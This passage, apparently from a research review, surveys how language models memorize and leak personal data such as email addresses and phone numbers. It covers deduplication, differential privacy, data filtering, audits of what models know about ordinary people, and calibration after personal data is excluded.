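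Luo and colleagues also gave the models only a person's name, or the name and one other detail. The largest model then produced the right email address about 0.06% of the time. Roughly four in five of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the owner's name. When the prompt contained strong hints, the models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data. The researchers conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated how much personal information models memorize.

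This conclusion is right about guessable addresses. If Lind's address follows her employer's usual pattern, a model can still guess it after it has been removed from the training set, and a correct guess is as useful to a spammer as a memorized address.

But the results don't show that models in general memorize few personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data included internal emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an empty email header. On average, the output contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails. The model couldn't have copied these from the prompts, which contained no names or addresses, but it may have produced some by chance by combining common names with the company's domain.

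### How often real details come out

Researchers first showed the problem at scale with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated 600,000 texts with the model and picked out 1,800 to which it gave an unusually high probability. Of these, 604 contained passages copied word for word from the training data, and about 13% of the copied passages included names or contact details. Given a short snippet of web text, the model produced one man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number, which appeared on only six web pages.

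That study shows that extraction is possible but not what share of personal details a model memorizes, because the researchers examined only the model's output. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, published in February 2026, started with personal details in the training data. The researchers used regular expressions to search the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens, and checked 1,750 of the matches by hand. They found 483 real email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They then gave six Pythia models, open research models trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each detail.

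The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. That is 66 and 13 of the 483. The rates differed greatly by type:

| Type of detail | 160 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
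| US phone numbers without +1 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, but the figures for phone numbers are based on only a handful of correct answers. The models also did better with longer prompts. Even with at most ten tokens of preceding text, the largest model got about a third of the characters right on average. A partial match can still reveal personal information, such as an area code that shows roughly where someone lives.

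The study measured discoverable memorization, so its rates are weak evidence of what a user would see by accident. It also made no comparison with details absent from the training data, so it can't rule out that the models guessed some of the email addresses. Guessing from a name can't explain the IP addresses, though. The rate for email addresses is far above the 1% that Luo and colleagues found, even though their model was larger. The two studies used different training data and selected details differently, so no single rate applies to language models in general.

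*Investigating How Pre-training Data Leakage Affects Models’ Reproduction and Detection Capabilities* (Kaneko and Baldwin, EMNLP 2025) appears to report a much higher rate. Kaneko and Baldwin examined the training data of six families of open models. They counted a text as containing personal information if it included even one name or one of twenty other details, such as a phone or card number. By this broad standard, 67% to 80% of the training data contained personal information. They then asked 25 models for real details from the data and found an average "reproduction rate" of 54.9%.

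However, this figure is the share of cases in which a model gave the real text a higher probability than a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot respond regarding this content", not the share of details that the models output. A model could give the real phone number a higher probability than a refusal and still be much more likely to output a wrong number. The smallest Pythia model scored 50.6%, although other tests show that small models memorize little. Post-training lowered the score of one OLMo model from 60.1% to 45.3%, probably by making refusals more likely rather than by removing anything the model had memorized.

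Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that models often output leaked information even when the training data contains little of it. Their evidence can't support this for personal information, because at least two-thirds of every dataset contained some. They also found that standard tests distinguished real personal details in the training data from altered copies 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests tended to do worse on models whose data contained less personal information. The models also differed in other ways, but if the pattern holds, filtering makes the personal details that remain harder to find in an audit.

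### Repetition and near-copies

The best-known way to reduce memorization is to remove duplicates from the training data. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) summarizes two findings from 2022. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models memorized much less after repeated passages were removed, and Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that sequences were easier to extract the more often they appeared. But removing duplicate documents doesn't remove an address that recurs in different documents. Lind's email address, for example, could appear at the bottom of hundreds of otherwise different messages.

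Joshi and Smith fine-tuned a model on 10,000 Enron emails, in which the most common address appeared 879 times. In one version of the data, they deleted the headers that contained repeated addresses. In another, they used a form of pseudonymization, keeping one real copy of each address and replacing the repeats with invented addresses. Deleting headers reduced the share of addresses they could extract by 69%, and replacing addresses reduced it by 81%. Replacement also did less harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose by 6% with replacement and 24% with deletion.

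How well a model memorizes a text depends partly on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting biographies and other texts up to 256 times each. The models memorized a text better when the same number of copies appeared in the smaller training set. In a separate set of experiments, models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. If a developer removes many harmless documents along with the personal ones, the personal details that remain make up a larger share of the training set and are probably easier to memorize as a result.

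Repetition predicts memorization much less well in some kinds of fine-tuning. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained a small model to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital reports. The patients' names appeared only in the reports, not in the plans the model learned to write, but the researchers could still extract some of them. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often it was extracted. The researchers suggest the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. A hospital can't assume a name is safe because it appears only once, or because the model wasn't trained to output it.

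A model can rebuild a text from what remains in its training data after exact copies are removed. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

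The training data still contained near-copies and shorter fragments of many passages, and other passages followed an easy pattern, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages and a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and the model again produced many of the removed passages. Neither experiment was about personal data, but the same problem applies to it. If a filter removes "marta.lind@example.com" but misses a page that gives the same address with a space in it, the model may still learn the address.

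### How one person's data affects another's

Borkar and colleagues studied how a model's memorization of one person's email address changes when a developer adds other people's addresses to the training data or removes them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted addresses from the Enron emails. Each address appeared exactly once, and the researchers first checked that the original model didn't produce it. They then prompted the fine-tuned model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses. They repeated the main experiments five times and found similar patterns with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and a collection of legal texts.

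They saved the model at ten points in each pass through the data and tested each saved version. Some addresses came out soon after the model had trained on them, and some of those later stopped coming out. Others came out only after the model had trained on more text that didn't include them. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses. If a developer finds no leaks right after training a model on some data and then trains it further, the earlier result may no longer hold.

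Overlapping fragments seem to be the main reason a model starts to output an email address it saw earlier in training. Suppose that the model has trained on john.mccarthy@gmail.com. Later text about other people called John, with other Gmail addresses, makes several pieces of that address more probable, and the model may then output the whole address. To test this, the researchers went back to the versions of the model in which 177 such addresses had first appeared, removed the later text that contained names from those addresses, and repeated that part of the training. The model then output only 10 of the 177 addresses.

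That result somewhat overstates the role of overlap, because other changes to the later text often had the same effect. When the researchers replaced it with different text from the same collection, without removing any names, the language model produced the addresses in only about 36% of trials. This smaller test covered just four addresses, but the difference between 36% and 6% still suggests that overlapping names matter. A simple statistical model based mainly on overlaps also predicted which of several addresses with the same first name the language model would produce, with 94% precision and 87% recall.

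In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ten separate models, the first on a tenth of the addresses and each later one on the previous model's addresses plus another tenth. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them, so doubling the number of addresses produced almost five times as many leaks. Adding new addresses also caused more of the earlier ones to leak. The researchers extracted over seven times as many addresses from the first tenth when the model was trained on all the addresses as when it was trained on that tenth alone.

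These results favor excluding addresses from training data. Leaving out half the addresses reduced the number extracted by 80%, and some of that benefit went to people whose addresses stayed in. A filter that misses Lind's address may therefore still protect her by removing her colleagues' addresses. When the model chose at random among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the number extracted rose faster than the number of addresses in the training data. With greedy decoding, it still rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses.

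The third experiment simulated requests for removal after training. The researchers extracted as many addresses as they could with a fixed set of prompts, deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The same prompts no longer produced the deleted addresses, but they produced others that had not appeared before. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this, since models retrained on the full data exposed fewer new addresses in all five comparisons.

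Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classifiers in 2022 and named it the onion effect. When they removed the training images most vulnerable to a privacy attack, other images became vulnerable. Borkar and colleagues think the newly exposed email addresses were close to being extractable from the start. The original model already gave them higher probabilities than addresses that were never extracted, and similar probabilities to the addresses extracted in the first round.

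This explains which addresses the model outputs next, but not fully why removing others pushes them over the threshold. Part of the reason may be that greedy decoding outputs only the most probable continuation of "john.", so if the first John's address is removed from the data, the next most probable one can take its place.

Adding addresses exposed old ones in the second experiment, and removing addresses did the same in the third. Removal shifted some of the risk to other people, but the third experiment doesn't show that it increases the total number of leaks, and repeated removal eventually brought the number extracted by those prompts to zero. Only removing a large share of personal data before training, rather than deleting a few addresses on request, clearly protected the people whose data remained. A developer who grants an erasure request should therefore test the new model for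 everyone's details, not just those of the person who asked.

It is unclear how far these effects apply to commercial models, because the largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters and the researchers fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones. They tested only email addresses, which share more fragments with one another than card numbers do. They removed data by retraining, so the results don't cover approximate unlearning, which changes a finished model without retraining it from the start.

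### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any single piece of text can change the model, so unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't depend on finding personal details. For each training example, the algorithm calculates how the model's parameters would change and shrinks the change if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds up the changes from many examples and adds random noise before adjusting the parameters.

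The guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any outcome, such as the model producing Lind's address in reply to a certain prompt:

P(outcome after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome after training on D′) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without Lind's page would output her address once in a million replies, a model trained with the page would do so at most about 7.4 times in a million. If the address is easy to guess, the model trained without the page may already output it often, and the guarantee doesn't lower that rate.

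In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and compared its next 50 with the original. They found no memorization, either exact or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some of its data.

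The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If Lind's address appears in six sequences, the protection for all six together weakens to an ε of 12. Because e¹² is about 163,000, the upper limit in the example rises from 7.4 in a million to about 16%. The real probability may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a serious leak. The man whose details GPT-2 reproduced was on exactly six pages. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2021 that proper protection would require grouping all the pages about each person, which is hard for the whole web because one page may mention many people.

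Differential privacy also makes a model less capable, most clearly in its knowledge of facts. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size. GPT-2, several years older, scored 6.0%. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, below Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

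Gemma 3 had different training data, so not all of this gap comes from differential privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) included Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training ended before the Wikipedia articles existed.

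This loss is hard to avoid because the training algorithm can hardly distinguish a rare harmless fact from a private one. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts without added noise, it learned those that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise added at an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each pass. VaultGemma learned some facts at an ε of 2, probably because its training averaged the noise over about half a million sequences at every step, so this threshold depends heavily on scale. But a model trained this way would still tend to learn neither the opening hours of Lind's pharmacy nor the news of her stroke.

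Fine-tuning with differential privacy needs less computation but protects only the fine-tuning data, not personal details the model memorized in pretraining. On the German hospital reports, Szep and colleagues found that it reduced one measure of name extraction by over 60%, more than any other method they tried. However, training was unstable, and results varied a lot between runs.

Exclusion and differential privacy fail to protect different kinds of personal data. A PII filter can remove every copy of an email address but miss a sentence about someone's stroke. Differential privacy limits that sentence's influence on the model even if nobody has identified it as personal, but it gives weak protection to an address that appears in many places. Google used both methods for VaultGemma, filtering out some personal information before training the model with differential privacy. Differential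 privacy also doesn't replace exclusion under the GDPR, because a developer who uses it still collects and processes the personal data in the training set.

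## Knowledge of people

A language model has knowledge of a person if it can correctly answer varied questions about them. Memorization covers only exact strings, and a model can have either one without the other. VaultGemma, for example, reproduced none of the training passages its developers tested but could still answer some general-knowledge questions. Researchers have also trained models that can recite someone's biography but can't answer when asked where that person was born.

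Most evidence on how excluding data from training affects a model's knowledge comes from small models trained on text about invented people, audits of finished models, and filters that removed text on medicine or dangerous biology, not from privacy filtering.

### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one fact per sentence in a fixed order, and pretrained small models on these texts alone. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them with the same kinds of questions about the other half.

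After 540 passes through the biographies, a model with 124 million parameters predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, had the same problem.

The results changed when each person had several biographies containing the same facts:

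| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the activations after the name revealed almost nothing about the employer. The classifier could predict the employer only from the token just before the employer's name, when the model had already processed the other facts. In effect, the model had learned that someone with a certain birth date, university and subject works at Meta, but had not linked the job to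 the person's name. With five varied biographies, the classifier could predict all six facts before any of them appeared. Changing the order of the facts makes any one neighboring fact a less reliable clue, so linking each fact to the name improves the model's predictions more.

A model doesn't always need several versions of a person's biography to answer questions about them. When the researchers mixed the questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly with only one biography per person. But questions and answers made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary web text.

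*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses similar data, cites earlier work showing that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large models do. The amount of repetition is less realistic, because developers don't usually train on a web page hundreds of times. A single page about Marta Lind would probably teach a model less than a single biography did in this experiment.

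### How mentions affect what a model knows

Texts about some people can also improve a model's recall of others. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of another 100,000 invented people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The classifier tests suggested that the celebrity texts had led the model to link facts to names in general.

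When a filter removes private individuals from training data but keeps public figures, as is usually planned, the remaining biographies may teach a model to recall facts by name. That would make it better at answering questions about any private individual whose page the filter missed. The effect depends on the texts being similar, though. In the experiment, replacing the celebrity biographies with general text from books and Wikipedia improved the model's English, but it still couldn't answer most questions about the original people.

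The number of mentions also matters. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that models have difficulty learning about the "long tail", the many people and things that few texts mention. For *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), He, He and colleagues counted mentions of people, places and other named things in Dolma, an 11-terabyte public training set. Of those with English names in the database they used, about two-thirds appeared fewer than 1,000 times and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

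They then tested whether a model recognizes a fact about two people equally well whichever person the question names first. One of the models confirmed that Diego Maradona has a brother called Raul, but not that Raul has a brother called Diego. A larger test used 1,005 married couples in which one partner appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other at most 1,000 times. OLMo 2 32B confirmed 70.9% of the marriages when the question started with the famous partner and 45.0% when it started with the other. When both partners were famous, the order made no significant difference.

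The researchers suggest that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence and so tend to come first, which matters because a model learns to predict text from left to right. The test counted every "yes" as recognition, so some of the gap could come from a greater tendency to output "yes" after a famous name. But if the pattern is real, an audit that starts from a private individual's name will miss some of what a model can say about them. Removing every page about the less famous partner from the training data would still leave mentions of the marriage on pages about the famous one.

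### What audits find about ordinary people

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a method for testing which facts a model has linked to a name. WikiMem inserts a name and a fact into a sentence, such as "Marta Lind's profession is pharmacist", and calculates the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the sentence, which is lower for more probable sentences. It repeats the calculation with 100 false alternatives to the fact, such as "carpenter".

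A name can make some answers more probable even if the model has learned nothing about the person. The method therefore repeats each sentence with similar-looking names and with a neutral phrase, "This person". With the settings Staufer used, the terms for the neutral phrase cancel out, leaving:

score = (average L with similar names) − (L with the real name)

A fact counts as learned if the true answer scores higher than all the false ones.

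Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people from Wikidata, a public database. Half were well-known people with a large web presence, and half were lesser-known people with a small one. The facts tested were occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender. When the true answer had to score highest in all 11 wordings of a sentence, Llama 3.1 8B had learned 38.8% of the facts about the well-known group and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known group. When one wording was enough, the figure for the well-known group was above 80%. The looser rule seems closer to European law, which counts any means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

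Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had learned only 6.9% of the facts about the lesser-known group, and nothing about 46 of those 100 people. An older Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had learned 13.5% of the facts. Staufer suggests that the developer may have filtered the newer model's training data or removed duplicates from it. That is plausible, but the audit can't rule out other differences in training as the cause.

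Everyone in that audit had a Wikidata entry, which most people don't. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 303 volunteers from 19 EU countries. Each volunteer entered their full name, chose three of 50 characteristics, gave the true answers and checked what the model produced. The model's top answer was right 45% of the time, but accuracy varied enormously:

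| Characteristic | Volunteers who chose it | Model was correct | Volunteer said it was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
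| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

GPT-4o did best on characteristics that have few common values or that a name suggests. Volunteers who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. The model did badly on occupation, although most of the volunteers who chose that characteristic said their occupation was online. If it had learned much about these volunteers from the web, it should have gotten more of their occupations right.

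Staufer and Morehouse argue that inference from names can't fully explain the model's accuracy, because the model correctly identified 61% of the characteristics that people had seen or put online and 32% of the others. This comparison is hard to interpret because gender, which a model can usually guess from a first name, was the most frequently chosen characteristic and one of those most often online.

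The tool also revealed part of each answer. GPT-4o had to complete sentences ending in two-letter fragments, one from the volunteer's true answer and 20 chosen at random. The random fragments always included a vowel, so the model could receive "bl" or "br" only if the volunteer's answer started with those letters. The researchers point out that the model did well on blue eyes as well as the more common brown, which suggests that it wasn't just choosing the most common color, but these hints could also have helped it. The researchers subtracted the results for "This person", which should reduce the effect of the hints but may not remove it.

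The 45% figure therefore probably overstates what GPT-4o would get right from a name alone. But someone who added a town or an employer to the prompt might learn more than these volunteers did.

The same study tested eight models on 100 famous people. At least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced for them were correct, compared with 4% for GPT-4o on the volunteers. A birth date is almost impossible to guess from a name, so this gap is the study's clearest sign that models know much less about ordinary people than about famous ones. All these results come from older models, and later ones may know more.

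### Filtering out a whole subject

Some of the best evidence on how much knowledge exclusion can remove comes from technical subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. On questions where the model had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no overall loss of knowledge outside biology.

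The knowledge was also hard to restore, even by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But the models did well when the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt, just as an assistant can report what it finds in a web search.

Rathi and Radford (2026) used a method closer to masking in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medicine from educational web text by filtering out either whole documents or individual medical tokens. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a marker and ignored the model's predictions for it during training. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

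Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. With the marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents removed, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computation. One likely reason is that documents about other subjects contain short medical passages, which a document filter leaves in. Rathi and Radford give a similar example from GPT-2, which learned some basic French from the few words occasionally quoted in its English training documents.

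These results suggest that excluding personal data could remove most knowledge of private individuals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and less well for broad tendencies such as toxic language. Lind's birth date and university are precise facts found in a small share of documents.

Information about people is harder to filter out than a technical subject such as medicine, which has its own vocabulary. A private individual's biography uses much the same words as a celebrity's, so a filter for private individuals has to separate texts that differ mainly in whom they describe. Names also appear in texts on every subject, so filtering mistakes could damage a model's knowledge of history, law or science.

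A page that the filter misses can also reveal more about a person than about a field such as medicine. A model trained on only a few stray medical pages will be bad at medicine, but a single missed biography may contain nearly everything the web says about someone, and the model needs no wider expertise to repeat it. An average removal score over thousands of people could therefore look excellent even if the model could still repeat many facts about a few of them.

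### What three kinds of exclusion should cost

A model should lose almost no knowledge when contact details are masked in its training data. Lind's phone number doesn't help a model answer questions about her career, or about pharmacies in general. The main loss would be useful public numbers, such as those of businesses and helplines, and any dates or codes that the filter masked by mistake. This prediction and the next one, about people-search sites, are based on how models learn separate facts about people.

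People-search sites compile profiles of private individuals, typically with their addresses and relatives. Excluding these sites from training data should greatly reduce a model's knowledge of people who appear in few other places and barely affect its knowledge of public figures. Several sites may present the same record in different layouts, which would give a model the kind of variety that helped so much in the biography experiments. Training on the profiles could also improve recall of other people, as training on celebrity biographies did. Excluding the sites should remove little general knowledge because their pages contain little besides these profiles.

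Masking the names of all private individuals should remove far more, since it breaks the link between a person and everything the text says about them. A small experiment by Jiang and colleagues with invented companies supports this, since their model could not name any company leaders after redaction. Their filter masked private and public people alike, so the result shows the knowledge lost by masking too much. Rewriting the text to remove only private information avoided most of that loss.

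In that experiment, the instructions stated which names were private. With web data, most of the lost knowledge would probably be about people who are neither clearly private nor clearly public, such as village mayors, minor novelists and witnesses in well-known trials. Each filter would have to classify them as one or the other, and a model could lose a good deal of local history if the filter masked them all.

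### How knowledge survives exclusion

Some knowledge can survive masking because a description can identify a person as well as a name does. Lind's masked biography still says that someone has run the island's only pharmacy since 2009 and studied in Uppsala. The classifier tests by Allen-Zhu and Li show that a model can link facts to one another without linking them to a name. A model trained on the masked page could therefore learn that the island's pharmacist studied in Uppsala. Anyone who knows the island could then learn about Lind by asking the model about the pharmacist.

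The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its biographies included names. Models in the experiment that had linked facts mainly to other facts answered few questions, so this kind of knowledge may come out only when a prompt closely resembles the original text. The risk should be higher if many pages use the same description in different contexts, because a description such as "the island's pharmacist" could then work much as a name does.

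Knowledge can also survive because a model infers a missing fact from others. In the biographies, the city where a person worked depended entirely on their employer, and the models tended to link the city to the company instead of the person. If a developer masked the city in one employee's biography, a model could still infer it from the company's name. A model could infer Lind's home just as easily if the training data includes which pharmacy she runs and where it is.

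A model can infer some things about a person without training on any text about them. If Marta Lind's name never appeared in the training data, a model given her name can still guess that she is a woman and perhaps that she speaks Swedish, because it has learned from texts about other people how names relate to gender and language. A model can also guess a user's traits from their writing. Removing every page about Lind wouldn't prevent these guesses, and when they are wrong, the model may state something false about her. Staufer and Morehouse recommend that policymakers treat consistent output about a person as personal data whether or not it is correct. Under that approach, a developer that had removed everything about someone from its training data could still have to deal with a request to correct or erase its model's output about them.

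## Calibration after exclusion

When exclusion leaves a model unable to answer questions about someone correctly, its confidence in those answers should fall too. A model that never learned Marta Lind's birth date does little harm if it assigns its guesses a probability near zero, but more if it gives a wrong date as confidently as it gives Marie Curie's birth date.

No study seems to have directly measured models' confidence before and after an ordinary privacy filter. The closest evidence comes from two controlled studies of small models, whose results appear to conflict. In one, models trained on invented biographies were overconfident about people missing from their training data. In the other, models trained on real text with nearly all names masked were better calibrated than ordinary models.

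### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted from earlier work. They sort n answers into M bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

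ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| ÷ n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions about people excluded from its training data, and the model gets five right. If it gives every answer 60% confidence, all the answers fall into one bin and the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.05 − 0.60| = 0.55. If it gives every answer 5% confidence, the ECE is 0, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it answers 95 of the questions wrong. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives a similar example with ten pictures, seven of them of cats. A program that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of 0, although it could do this without processing the pictures. Good calibration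 also doesn't rule out false statements, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyzes how the two are related.

Researchers therefore often report other measures too. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

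The table adds a third model to the example. This model also gets five answers right, but it gives 50% confidence to eight answers, four of which are right, and 1% to the other 92, one of which is right.

| Confidence in the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5% for all | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 50% for eight, 1% for the rest | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

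Only the added model would help a user decide which answers to check and which to ignore.

An assistant could also have a low overall ECE and still be badly overconfident about everyone its developer excluded, when few test questions concern them. If one test question in 100 concerns an excluded person, a gap of 0.55 between confidence and accuracy on those questions adds at most 0.0055 to the total.

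### How researchers read a model's confidence

Because a model has no single confidence value, researchers estimate its confidence from the probability of the answer's tokens, from how often its answers to a repeated question agree, or by asking it to state a percentage. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ten methods on PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects. For models trained to follow instructions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.59 with stated percentages and 0.41 with token probabilities. It was only 0.08 with P(IK), short for "I know", which estimates whether the model can answer a question. Another method, based on the model's attention scores, was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05, but did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

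Users mostly see stated confidence, which did worst in that comparison. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric rather than the model's internal uncertainty. Users may also trust a precise percentage too much, even if such percentages are accurate on average.

Post-training affects calibration as well. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base models and post-trained assistants with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Assistants were not reliably calibrated,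 and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to pretraining. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering the probability of those answers would improve its predictions. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of a certain kind remains. They assume that training tends to find such easy improvements, and their experiments support this.

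This argument applies to questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training data, which questions about excluded people may not. If no text about Lind remains, the model makes no predictions about her during training, so nothing directly corrects a tendency to guess confidently when her name appears.

### Confidence about people missing from the training data

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues tested a small version of this problem. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, using the same six kinds of facts as Allen-Zhu and Li. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each kind of fact and, for each person, used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so the model couldn't do well just by reciting a sentence. They also tested the model on 16,000 invented people who appeared in none of the biographies.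 A real person would be in the same position if a filter removed every mention of them from the training data.

Because the researchers chose the facts at random, they could calculate how confident a model should be when it has no information about a person. A calibrated model would give each of the 200 possible universities a probability of 0.5% and each of the 500 possible employers 0.2%.

To compare the model with this ideal, they used its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true answer. For universities, the ideal loss for a stranger is ln 200, or about 5.3. If a model put 90% of the probability on one wrong university and spread the rest evenly over the others, its loss would be about 7.6. A loss above the ideal means the model's predictions are worse than predictions based only on how common each answer is.

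Early in training, the model learned how common the answers were, and then its loss plateaued. During the plateau, it had learned almost nothing about individuals, and its confidence was about right for someone it had no information about. Soon after it started to learn facts about the people in the biographies, its loss on people who weren't in them rose above the ideal because it had become overconfident in wrong answers about those people.

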